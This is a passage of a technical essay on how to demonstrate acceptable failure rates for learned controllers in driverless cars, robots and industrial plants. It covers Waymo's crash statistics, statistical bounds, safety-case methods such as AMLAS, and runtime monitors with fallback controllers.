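The best-known use of the zero-failure bound concerns driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human driving in the United States resulted in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

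Self-driving cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A single death raises that distance to about 435 million miles, and three deaths raise it to about 710 million. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that showing a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before putting the cars on sale.

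Driverless Future, a website about automated driving, objected that RAND had counted deaths instead of fatal crashes, even though one crash can kill several people. The objection is fair, but counting crashes makes safety slightly harder to demonstrate, since fatal crashes are rarer than deaths. The site also calculated that 67 million miles would be enough at 50% confidence. That is a very weak test, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have an even chance of passing it.

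### What driverless mileage now settles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation. Its comparison with human drivers covers surface streets in five areas and counts crashes regardless of fault. The counts below are approximate and derived from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
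|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |

These numbers are enough to settle the comparison for injury crashes, airbag crashes, and serious injuries and deaths taken together, at least against the average driver on this kind of road. If the expected number of crashes causing serious injury or death over this distance were more than 7.75, the chance of seeing three or fewer would be less than 5%. Even 7.75 is less than a seventh of the human figure.

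Waymo's totals don't show whether its cars have a lower rate of deaths alone than human drivers. At the national rate, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would barely show a lower rate with 95% confidence. Waymo says its mileage is still too low to test fatal crashes separately, and it does not report them as their own category. The totals also don't show whether Waymo is safer in each city. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about two serious crashes over Waymo's 8.6 million miles. Waymo had none, but a fleet no better than human drivers would have had a 15% chance of also having none.

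An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, supports the main finding. It examined about 50 million driverless miles and counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer such crashes than for human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. In Austin, where the sample was small, the crash rate was 4% higher than for human drivers.

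Several features of the comparison could make driverless cars look safer than they are. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the institute's study did not include motorways, where human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes. Driverless cars also often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Waymo answers that its airbags fire whether or not anybody is inside, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as injury crashes did. Empty seats are therefore unlikely to explain most of the difference.

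Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

The smallest improvement was in rear-end crashes. Waymo had 88 of these with injuries, compared with an expected 169, so they now make up nearly half of its injury crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 of the company's more serious crashes and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Waymo's total includes those crashes and is still much lower than the human total.

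These figures count crashes, so they don't show how often the cars pass stopped school buses.

### When observations are not independent

The zero-failure bound assumes that runs are independent, but consecutive time steps seldom are. A robot that acts 20 times a second takes 12,000 steps in ten minutes, but it may spend all of them carrying one box down one aisle. Treating those steps as independent would give a bound of 3/12,000, or 0.025% per step.

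If each step has correlation ρ with the next, and the correlation fades at a constant rate from there, N steps contain about as much information about an average as

N × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.99, the 12,000 steps are worth about 60, and the bound rises to about 5%. The formula is only a rough guide for rare failures, because engineers usually estimate ρ from ordinary behaviour and failures may cluster more strongly.

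Counting whole runs avoids most of this problem, but runs can be correlated too. Suppose an operator collects 3,000 clean runs by testing 100 times in each of 30 warehouses. If two runs in the same warehouse have a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 runs are worth about

3,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.1) = 275

independent ones. The bound is then about 1.1% instead of 0.1%. More runs in the same buildings would hardly help. The operator would do better to test in more warehouses.

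### What a software update does to earlier evidence

A failure rate applies only to the software version on which it was measured. If nothing is known about how an update changes a controller's behaviour, the count of clean runs restarts at zero. Earlier versions of Waymo's software had driven tens of millions of miles before the August 2025 release that introduced the school-bus fault, and nothing in that record indicated the fault.

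Waymo's published comparison combines the miles driven by all its software releases. The company says that splitting the miles by release would leave too few in each group for a useful comparison, and that researchers commonly pool different versions of a safety technology. Pooling is a reasonable way to measure the service's record so far, but it gives weaker evidence about the current release.

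Pooled data are no longer needed for some severities. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million miles to the end of March, so the fleet drove about 50 million in the following three months. At that pace, a release that stays in use for two months covers about 34 million miles. Human drivers would have about seven serious crashes in that distance, so a release with one or none would look clearly better. For deaths, 34 million miles without one would only give an upper bound of about 9 per 100 million miles, which is eight times the human rate.

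Developers can keep some of the old evidence if they can show that an update changes little. With hand-written software, an engineer may be able to trace which functions a change affects, but retraining a neural network can alter its response to every input. Developers can replay recorded situations through the old and new versions and examine every difference, but the new version may steer the machine into unrecorded situations.

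### The case against testing for very low rates

In 1993, two papers argued that testing could not establish the lowest failure rates demanded of software. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA based their argument on the time required. At 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, one failure is expected every 114,000 years of operation, and running many copies at once doesn't shorten the test enough.

Hardware engineers usually achieve very low failure rates by using several components that rarely fail together. Two programs that each fail once in about 30,000 hours would fail together at a rate of around 10⁻⁹ per hour if their failures were independent. But different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, so independence has to be demonstrated. The only direct way to do that is to measure how often the programs fail together, so redundancy does not remove the need to measure a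 rate of around 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record says about the future. If an observer knows nothing else about a program and gives all failure rates equal weight beforehand, the probability that a program with t clean hours will complete another s hours without failing is

t / (t + s).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is only one half. A 10⁻⁹ chance of failure in the next hour would require about a billion failure-free hours.

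Some such software may well have a failure rate below 10⁻⁹, but test results alone can't show that it does. Testing can support claims about more moderate rates. A thousand robots could collect the 3 million failure-free hours needed for 10⁻⁶ per hour in about four months, provided that nobody changed the software in the meantime.

### Counting what was known before the test

Engineers usually have some evidence about a system before they test it, such as proofs of some properties, results from similar products or a long record from an earlier release. Bayesian statistics combines this evidence with test results, but it normally requires a complete probability distribution over possible failure rates. An assessor who has to invent that distribution can easily choose one that already assumes the threshold is met.

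Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues set out in 2011, asks for less. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure probability is at most some low value a. To support a weaker claim, that it is at most b, the calculation uses the least favourable distribution that fits this statement. All of θ then sits exactly at a, and the rest sits just above b. After N clean runs, the confidence in the claim is at least

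θ(1 − a)ᴺ / [θ(1 − a)ᴺ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ᴺ].

Take a = 10⁻⁴ and b = 10⁻³, with a target of 95% confidence.

| Confidence before testing that p ≤ 10⁻⁴ | Clean runs needed to show p ≤ 10⁻³ |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

Strong earlier evidence makes most of the testing unnecessary. An assessor who starts only 50% confident that the threshold is met saves no runs compared with the 2,995 that the zero-failure bound requires, although "confidence" has a slightly different meaning in each case.

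Even with this method, a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour is impractical to test. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the rate is no higher than 10⁻¹⁰ would still need about 830 million failure-free hours to be 95% confident that it is no higher than 10⁻⁹. Nearly all the support for the claim has to come from earlier evidence, and without agreed good practice for learned controllers it is hard to say what would justify that initial confidence.

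### Proving part and sampling the rest

Another reply is to divide the problem. Ray and Thakkar combine mathematical proof with random testing. If an engineer can prove that a program works on all but a share w of its inputs, failures can occur only in that remainder, and all the test runs can go there. To show a total failure probability of at most τ, the engineer needs about

3w / τ

clean runs in the remainder. For τ = 10⁻⁹, proving all but a thousandth of the inputs cuts the requirement from 3 billion runs to 3 million. Proving all but a millionth cuts it to 3,000.

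Ray and Thakkar's tool found the exact rate for 59 of 126 small test programs, which took whole numbers as inputs and performed simple arithmetic. A neural network that steers from camera images is much harder to analyse, and there may be no practical way to prove that it works on 99.9% of possible images. Proof is more realistic for a simple program around the controller, such as the one Thumm and colleagues used to check whether a robot arm could still stop in time.

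The saving also depends on knowing how often the unproved inputs occur. If they make up two thousandths of real use rather than one thousandth, the same tests support a bound twice as high. Ray and Thakkar assume that the distribution of inputs is known exactly and leave the uncertain case to later work.

### Making rare failures common in simulation

In importance sampling, engineers make dangerous conditions much more common in a simulator than they are in reality, then correct for this by weighting each run. The weight is the probability of the run's conditions in real use divided by their probability in the simulation. The estimated failure probability is the sum of the failed runs' weights divided by the total number of runs.

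Suppose a warehouse robot meets a wet floor in one run in 1,000 and fails in 1% of those runs. If it never fails on a dry floor, its overall failure probability is 10⁻⁵. Ordinary simulation would need 5 million runs to see about 50 failures. If the engineers instead make the floor wet in half of the runs, each wet run has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. In 10,000 runs, about 50 will fail, and the estimate is

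50 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 10⁻⁵.

They have the same number of failures with one five-hundredth of the runs.

Unexpected failures can make the estimate too low. Suppose the robot also fails in one of every 100,000 runs on a dry floor, which doubles the true failure probability. The simulation includes only 5,000 dry runs, so there is a 95% chance that it shows no dry failures. The estimate would then be about half the true value, and the results would not reveal the error.

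Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, worked out a bound that allows for this. They start with a set of states from which a controller should be able to operate safely according to a simplified model. They then look for failures in a more realistic simulator, train a statistical model to outline the region where failures occur, and draw a share α of the further runs from that region. The remaining runs come from the ordinary distribution, which keeps every weight below W = 1/(1 − α). If Z is the weight of a failed run and zero for a successful one, then with confidence 1 − β the failure probability is at most

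mean of Z + √(2V ln(2/β) / N) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)),

where V is the sample variance of Z and N is the number of runs.

In one test, a car followed another under adaptive cruise control. The simplified model assumed the car could brake at 8 metres per second squared, but in the simulator it braked at only 3. About 0.85% of the supposedly safe starting states led to a collision. As the number of runs grew, the new bound approached this value faster than a bound from ordinary sampling did. In a second test, a simulated drone had to stay within a range of heights. The true value was about 0.0137, and after a million runs the new bound was 0.0138 and the ordinary one was 0.0143.

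Those results are a real but small improvement, and neither involved a very rare failure. The last term also limits how low the bound can go. At 95% confidence, the bound is at least 8.6/N, however well the engineers choose the region, whereas a clean record in ordinary sampling gives 3/N. For the warehouse robot, the estimate after 10,000 runs is 10⁻⁵, but the guaranteed bound is about 1.7 × 10⁻³, because 5,000 dry runs can't rule out a dry failure rate of a few in 10,000. To claim a much lower bound, the engineers would need separate evidence that dry floors are safe.

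### Deploying, rejecting or abstaining

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated tests to give one of three answers for a learned controller of an industrial process: deploy, do not deploy or abstain. If the answer is abstain, the plant runs on a conventional controller.

The operator writes down a "deployment contract", which states the expected mix of conditions, the highest acceptable failure probability (5% by default) and an error rate for the decision itself (10% by default). The software then searches for conditions near the border between success and failure, giving more weight to those that are likely under the contract. A neural network uses the results to predict the controller's failure probability, p̂. A conformal method adds a safety margin, q, based on 500 other controllers whose failure rates have been measured separately. The software recommends deployment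 if p̂ + q is at most 5%, rejects the controller if p̂ alone is above 5%, and otherwise abstains.

Jang and colleagues tested this method on a simulated paper mill and a simulated chemical plant. It gave a definite answer for 88.6% of controllers, and 4.4% of those it recommended for deployment were unsafe. The best competing method gave a definite answer for 79.8%, and 8.6% of those it recommended were unsafe. When consecutive observations were correlated, the first method's error rate rose to 8.2%, and calibrating on blocks of time reduced it to 6.1%.

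The formal guarantee is weaker than the 4.4% may suggest. It limits controllers that are both unsafe and recommended to at most 10% of all candidates. If the software recommended only a fifth of the candidates, half of those could be unsafe without breaking the guarantee. The guarantee also applies only to new controllers from the same population as the 500 used for calibration. Those 500 differed only in their training settings and random starting points, so the guarantee would not cover a controller with a new design.

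The 5% is far higher than the failure rates industry accepts for safety functions. A run lasts 8 hours in the paper mill and 48 in the chemical plant, so 5% per run is about 6 × 10⁻³ failures per hour in the mill and 10⁻³ in the plant. The loosest safety integrity level allows 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, which is about 600 times lower than the mill's rate and 100 times lower than the plant's.

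The two kinds of failure differ, however. Jang and colleagues score each run on how often the process broke its limits, how bad the worst cases were and how long recovery took, and a run fails if it scores below 0.8. In the paper mill, the limits concern the weight and moisture of the paper, so a failure may mean only a spoiled batch. If one in 1,000 of these failures led to danger, a rate of 6 × 10⁻³ failures per hour would mean 6 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, which is within the range for the loosest level. A 5% limit can therefore be sensible for a controller backed by an independent shutdown system, but it would be far too high for the shutdown system itself. Jang and colleagues say their method should not replace certification in fields such as aviation and medical devices.

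### The tested conditions and the real ones

All these bounds apply to the mix of conditions in the test. Damera and colleagues also tested a second controller that, from earlier analysis, they knew could come too close to the worker. It passed the same 30 standard runs as the good one. They then searched within the declared limits for a difficult combination of conditions, with large errors in the robot's estimates of its own position and the worker's. Under those conditions, the controller broke the distance rule in 6 of 22 runs and once came within 0.14 metres of the worker. This doesn't contradict the 9.5% bound, since such conditions may be rare in ordinary use. But in a warehouse where they were common, the robot would be much more dangerous than the 30 runs suggested.

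An operator can allow for a limited change in conditions. If no condition is more than c times as common in service as in the test, the failure probability in service is at most c times as high. Suppose a test had 3,000 runs without a failure, 1% of them at night, and the operator then moves to a site where 20% of the work is at night. Here c is 20, so the upper bound on the failure probability rises from 0.1% to 2%. If the test included no night runs, c is infinite and the test gives no bound for the new site.

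The DEPLOY-RL results suggest that a guarantee can weaken quickly as real conditions depart from the contract. With a 10% difference, the share of unsafe controllers among those recommended rose from 4.4% to 7.2%. With a 30% difference, it rose to 19.4%, although regular recalibration reduced this to 9.2%.

Simulators add another source of error, because a simulated success may correspond to a real failure. For the same mix of conditions,

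P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + P(real failure that the simulator misses).

More simulation reduces the uncertainty only in the first term. To estimate the second, engineers have to repeat some of the simulated runs on the real machine. If they repeat 300 and see no failure that the simulator missed, the zero-failure bound for the second term is 1%, so the total bound cannot fall below 1% however many more simulations they run.

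Jang and colleagues compared their paper-mill simulator with production records, checking the spread of each measurement, how it varied over time and how the process responded to sudden changes. Such checks can reveal a bad simulator, but they don't measure how often the simulator misses a failure. The researchers accept that their guarantees hold only relative to the simulator, and they recommend first running a new controller in "shadow mode", where it receives live data but doesn't control the plant. This shows how the controller responds to real sensors, but not how the plant would have responded to the controller's actions.

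## Using risk thresholds in a safety case

A safety case combines test runs, simulations and shadow-mode records, each of which supports only part of the claim that a controller is safe enough. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe a safety case as a set of evidence with a clear and defensible argument for a claim about a system's safety in a particular operating context. An acceptance threshold becomes one of the claims in that argument and must be supported.

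### From requirement to evidence

In the earlier invented example, the developers of a driverless shuttle allowed 4 × 10⁻⁸ pedestrian deaths per hour of operation and assigned a quarter of that allowance to mistakes by the learned controller. They need a behavioural limit whose violations the shuttle can record. They could define a deviation as beginning when the shuttle can no longer stop at least one metre short of a pedestrian in its path.

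| Step | Claim | Support | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System requirement | At most 4 × 10⁻⁸ pedestrian deaths per hour | Accident data for similar vehicles | The data come from quieter streets |
| Controller's share | At most 10⁻⁸ of these deaths per hour | The risk budget | The team overlooked a hazard |
| Behavioural limit | Any dangerous act by the controller breaks the one-metre rule | Hazard analysis | A swerve endangers people who were not in the path |
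| Severity | At most one deviation in 10,000 kills a pedestrian | Simulated deviations | Real deviations happen mostly near crowds |
| Deviation rate | At most 10⁻⁴ deviations per hour | 30,000 hours without a deviation | The log misses deviations, or the software has changed |

A hundred shuttles running ten hours a day could collect the 30,000 hours in a month, which is enough for 95% confidence.

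The doubts need to be examined as thoroughly as the evidence. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-case templates for the British government's defence laboratory, call them defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, such as several deviations in the first week at a new site. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For example, if the shuttle's sensors miss a pedestrian, its log shows no deviation, so the 30,000 hours may appear free of deviations only because the sensors missed them. More driving with the same log would not remove this doubt, but checking the log against a roadside camera might.

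Bloomfield and colleagues write defeaters (reasons to doubt the argument) into the argument itself and add claims and evidence to answer them. They consider it a research problem to calculate how much the remaining doubts should reduce confidence. Engineers often simply judge whether a doubt still matters.

### The six stages of AMLAS

Paterson and colleagues at the University of York created AMLAS, a method for building this kind of argument while a team develops a machine-learning component. Their running example is a camera system that detects stop signs for a driverless car.

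1. **Scoping.** The team describes the component, the vehicle and the operating conditions, and decides which safety requirements the component must meet.
2. **Requirements.** The team translates these into quantities that machine-learning engineers can test, covering both performance and robustness to conditions such as fog and glare.
3. **Data management.** The team shows that its data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete enough. It keeps the verification data separate from development.
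4. **Model learning.** Developers train candidate models, record the reasons for their choices and run internal tests.
5. **Verification.** The team tests the chosen model on difficult cases, independently of its development, and proves some properties mathematically where this is practical.
6. **Deployment.** The team tests the model on the vehicle's hardware and plans how to monitor it in service.

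A problem at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one.

The team first sets the threshold for the stop-sign detector as a number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver. Dividing this by the number of signs in 1,000 miles gives the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The team then uses the camera's frame rate, the decision software and the braking distance to turn that chance into a requirement for single images. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it. The engineers translate this into a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines missed signs, false detections and position errors.

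Paterson and colleagues present these numbers as illustrations and do not calculate one from another, which could matter in a real safety case. For example, a detector that finds signs in 95% of frames on average will almost never miss a whole sign if its misses are random, but if it misses every frame of one sign in twenty, the car would drive through one stop sign in twenty. Their limit on false detections, under 1% of frames, would allow up to 18 false frames a minute at 30 frames a second, which the decision software has to make harmless. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that how to define precise metrics for such requirements remains an open question.

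### A vehicle that learns by trial and error

AMLAS assumes that a model learns from labelled examples. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapt it to controllers that learn by acting and receiving rewards. They demonstrate the adapted method, AMLAS-RL, on a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in eight zones that could damage its cargo.

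At the scoping stage, they set three requirements. The vehicle must reach its goal before running out of energy in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions. The 60% came from "domain knowledge", and the 20 steps from a hazard study. They explain that recovering a damaged vehicle puts staff at risk, but they don't explain why a 10% collision rate is acceptable.

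At the requirements stage, the engineers could use the system requirements directly, without changes, because the controller has complete control of the vehicle. AMLAS-RL changes the data management stage most. A reinforcement learner produces its own data as it acts, so the team writes a training plan and a test plan instead of assembling a dataset. An independent team writes a verification plan that the developers are not allowed to see.

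For model learning, the developers rewarded the vehicle for getting closer to the goal and penalised it by 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and by 10 for a collision. They then tested the vehicle, and the verification team ran its own tests, including some in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle. The verification team also built a simplified statistical model of the vehicle's behaviour from 5,000 further runs.

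| Test | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | At least 60% | At most 20 in a mission | At most 10% |
| Developers' test, 1,000 runs | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| Verification, 500 random starts | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Verification, 250 starts near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |
| Statistical model | 60.4% | 17.52 | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues concluded that the vehicle met its requirements in general but not when it started near the obstacle, and they advised returning to the data-management stage. The vehicle therefore never reached deployment, where the team would have tested whole deliveries and recorded the sequences of actions that led to failures.

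Going back was sensible, but the results don't show a clear pass or fail. The vehicle reached the goal in 60.2% of 1,000 runs, which shows with 95% confidence only that its true rate is above about 58%. From the difficult starts it reached the goal in 57.6% of runs, but a vehicle with a true rate of exactly 60% would do that badly about a quarter of the time. Somebody also has to decide whether the 60% threshold should apply to difficult starts or only to the average mission.

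The rule about unsafe zones has a different problem. It sets a behavioural limit of 20 steps in the zones for each mission, but Imrie and colleagues compare that limit with an average across missions. If half the missions spent no steps in the zones and the other half spent 32, the average would be 16, yet half the missions would break the limit. The requirement has no acceptance threshold for how many missions may do so.

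Even a formal requirement needs checking. The printed version swaps the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so the formulas would require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The intended meaning is clear from the reported results.

### Looking for hazardous actions

A failure rate covers only the failures somebody thought to count. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) therefore start with the losses they want to prevent and ask which actions of a learned controller could lead to them. They adapt the hazard analysis in the *STPA Handbook*, which looks for four kinds of unsafe control action: failing to act, acting when no action is needed, acting at the wrong time, and stopping too soon or continuing too long.

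The original method requires a diagram of the control system, but a neural network does not divide into parts that an engineer can analyse this way. Senczyszyn and colleagues instead divide the mission into phases and test each one with disturbances such as wind, sensor noise and delays. They use the failures to change the training or restrict the operating conditions.

In a case study by Senczyszyn and colleagues, a simulated drone delivers a package in a forest and must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. They divided the mission into navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing, and reported results for obstacle avoidance. With one tree in the way, the drone succeeded in every run in still air and at a wind speed of 2.25 metres per second. The success rate fell to 95% at 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. With three trees and no wind, the success rate was 90%. They attributed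 the failures mainly to avoidance movements of the wrong size, usually too weak.

They concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second, around obstacles like those in training. The evidence for this is weak. They describe 20 runs per scenario, so at 95% confidence the failure probability could be as high as 14% even if every run succeeded, and 22% if one failed. In still air, the drone also came within 0.25 metres of the tree, which broke their safety constraint but did not cause a crash. They added wind to the training and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but did not report whether these changes helped.

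RL-STPA is more useful for deciding what to measure than how much risk is acceptable. Its cycle of testing and retraining ends when the dangers have fallen "to a level that meets the mission objectives", and the analyst has to choose that level. AMLAS leaves the same choice to the people who write the system requirements.

### A monitor, a fallback and a switching rule

If engineers can't show that a controller deviates rarely enough, they may be able to show that something else will contain its deviations. Runtime assurance does this with a monitor, a simpler fallback controller and a rule for switching between the two controllers. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this because tests and proofs before deployment cannot cover everything a learned system will meet.

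The classic design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It relies on a recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback can still keep the machine safe. The monitor must switch to the fallback before the machine leaves this region.

Around 2020, Phan, Grosu and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. One example is a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 metres per second and a maximum braking rate of 1.6 metres per second squared. Its braking distance at speed v is v²/(2 × 1.6), or 0.2 metres at top speed. Adding a safety distance of 0.2 metres and a centimetre for gaps between the sensors gives 0.41 metres. If the network's next action would bring the rover closer than 0.41 metres to an obstacle at top speed, the fallback brakes and steers away. The network regains control only once the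 nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which prevents rapid switching between the network and the fallback.

In the original Simplex design, the fallback stayed in control until someone re-enabled the main controller. Phan and colleagues instead retrained the network while the fallback was in control. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs. On 1,000 separate test runs, retraining reduced the number of runs in which the network proposed an unrecoverable action from 100 to 8 and raised the number that reached the target from 865 to 970.

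The safety guarantee depends on an accurate model of the rover and full knowledge of its state. A fallback also needs enough time to work. In a second example, an insulin controller, the fallback can only switch off the pump, because it cannot remove insulin already in the body.

A cautious estimate of the recoverable region makes the monitor interrupt a good controller too often, so recent work tries to make the fallback less restrictive. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) give a mobile robot several fallback controllers and compute the safe region for its current situation as it drives. The robot remained safe when they introduced faults and when its main controller was a network trained to imitate demonstrations.

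### How the claim changes

Suppose the shuttle's controller would deviate λ times an hour if nothing stopped it. Let m be the probability that the monitor reacts too late or not at all, and b the probability that the fallback fails after a timely switch. The rate of deviations that nobody contains is

λ × [m + (1 − m) × b].

If a controller deviates once every ten hours, λ is 0.1 per hour. To keep the rate at or below 10⁻⁴ per hour, the expression in brackets can be at most 0.001. The controller could therefore deviate 1,000 times as often as before if the monitor and the fallback each failed at most about once in 2,000 deviations.

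Runtime assurance doesn't automatically reduce the amount of testing. To show by testing alone that the monitor misses at most one deviation in 2,000, the engineers would need to observe about 6,000 deviations with no misses. At one deviation every ten hours, that is 60,000 hours of driving, twice what they needed to test the controller directly. Runtime assurance saves work only if they can provoke deviations on a test track or prove that the simpler parts work.

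False alarms also add risk. If the monitor needlessly hands control to the fallback once an hour, and the fallback fails in one of every 2,000 such handovers, the result is 5 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, which is five times the whole allowance.

An attraction of this approach is that developers might retrain the controller without rewriting the safety case. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, worked out when this is justified. They found a flaw in monitors that test each proposed action separately. Suppose a monitor wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe actions, and a controller keeps proposing new ones until one passes. If the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of ten unsafe proposals is

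1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%,

and for 50 proposals it is 92%. The controller need not be malicious, because many planners routinely try again after a rejection.

Wan and colleagues solve this by having the monitor work out a set of permitted actions before it sees any proposal. If εₜ is the probability that the set at step t contains an unsafe action, and η is the probability that the safety argument for the fallback fails, then

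P(violation) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T + η.

The bound holds for any controller, even one replaced during a run, as long as it cannot bypass the monitor. But the errors add up over time. At ten decisions a second, giving the monitor half of the shuttle's 10⁻⁴ allowance leaves it only 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ per decision.

They also proved that no monitor can make up for missing information. If an empty street and a street with a hidden child produce identical sensor readings, the monitor has to treat them alike. A monitor that lets the shuttle proceed in at most 1% of the dangerous cases will then let it proceed in at most 1% of the safe ones.

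### When failures share a cause

Suppose the controller mishandles one pedestrian encounter in 1,000, and the monitor is blind in one in 1,000. If the failures were independent, both would happen together in one encounter in a million. But they may both depend on the same camera. Assume that low sun affects 1% of encounters, and that the controller and the monitor each fail in 9% of those and in 0.01% of the rest. Each still fails in about one encounter in 1,000 overall. The probability that both fail is now

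0.01 × 0.09² + 0.99 × 0.0001² ≈ 8.1 × 10⁻⁵,

about 81 times as high. The monitor misses 8% of the controller's mistakes instead of 0.1%. Even this calculation assumes that the two fail independently of each other in low sun. If they always failed in the same encounters, the monitor would catch nothing and the joint rate would be one in 1,000.

Bloomfield and colleagues give a smaller example, in which two object detectors each find 85% of vehicles. Multiplying their miss rates (0.15 × 0.15) suggests that both miss about 2% of vehicles. Using this figure requires test results showing that the failures are independent. Without those results, the detectors could both miss as many as 15%. The templates suggest using different kinds of sensor and separate computers, or estimating the dependence between failures and including it in the calculation. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) similarly argues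 that copies of a learned component remain vulnerable to shared design faults, and it combines different algorithms in the perception system to reduce these faults.

### Rigour instead of a failure rate

Some industries avoid claiming a failure rate for software. Under DO-178C, the main standard for software on civil aircraft, engineers assign software one of five levels according to the worst effect its failure could have. Level A, for failures that could prevent a safe flight and landing, has 71 objectives, while level D, for minor effects, has 26. The objectives cover activities such as planning, reviews, tests and tracing each piece of code to a requirement. Meeting the level A objectives does not justify claiming that the software fails less than once in a billion hours.

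The case for this approach is that nobody could test such a claim before the aircraft enters service, but an inspector can check whether a team reviewed its requirements and tested its code. Careful development can also prevent systematic faults that a short test would miss. A numerical claim may look precise but depend on an unrealistic simulator or an unproven assumption of independence.

The case for estimating failure rates is that people harmed by a machine care how often it fails, and a well-documented process may still produce a dangerous controller. An estimated rate can be compared with an acceptance threshold, and experience can prove it wrong. Process rules written for conventional software also fit neural networks badly. Level A requires tests that exercise every decision in the code, but a network runs much the same code for every input, so a few tests may cover all of it and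 reveal little about what the network has learned.

For new technologies, Bloomfield and colleagues see a trend away from detailed conformity with standards and towards arguments about outcomes. In their own templates they use both approaches, measuring the performance of the learned component but implementing the recovery actions in conventional software, for which established engineering methods exist.

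### One probability from several kinds of evidence

Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, built a tool that combines tests, mathematical proofs and stated assumptions into a single probability. The user divides a system into components and writes a contract for each, which specifies what the component guarantees under which conditions. If tests or assumptions show that two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold together with a probability of at least

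p₁ + p₂ − 1.

For 99% and 98%, the rule gives 97%. It works even if the components tend to fail together, so it avoids the mistake of multiplying failure probabilities. The tool does multiply the confidence levels, which requires the pieces of evidence to be independent.

Vin and colleagues tested it on a simulated car that must brake before it gets too close to the car in front. The car takes the median of three distance estimates, from a radar, a laser and a learned camera system. They assumed that the radar and the laser met their manufacturers' specifications, and proved that the median is then accurate whenever conditions suit both sensors. The proof covered 35% of the simulated situations, so they could spend all their testing time on the other 65%. They also proved that the control software brakes when the measured distance is too short, and assumed that full braking slows the car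 as expected with a probability of at least 99%.

After eight hours of simulation, the tool showed that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of runs, with 99.8% confidence. Testing the whole system for the same time gave 91.55%. For a drone flying along a wall in wind, the combined method gave 99.81% and whole-system testing gave 99.61%.

Developers who change one component need to repeat only the tests and proofs that depend on it. The proofs may also become quicker to write. Vin and colleagues spent a long time writing the car's proofs by hand, but Claude Code, an AI coding tool, wrote the drone's in a few minutes. A proof checker verified both sets.

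The guaranteed rates are far from the thresholds for dangerous machines. The car could break its distance rule in one run in 18, and the drone could break its flight rules in one flight in 500. Because of the assumption about braking, further testing could not raise the car's guaranteed probability of keeping its distance rule above 99%. Both results apply only to the simulator. If a sensor failed to meet its specification on a real road, the true probability would fall, but the calculated one would not change.

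## Monitoring and reporting after deployment

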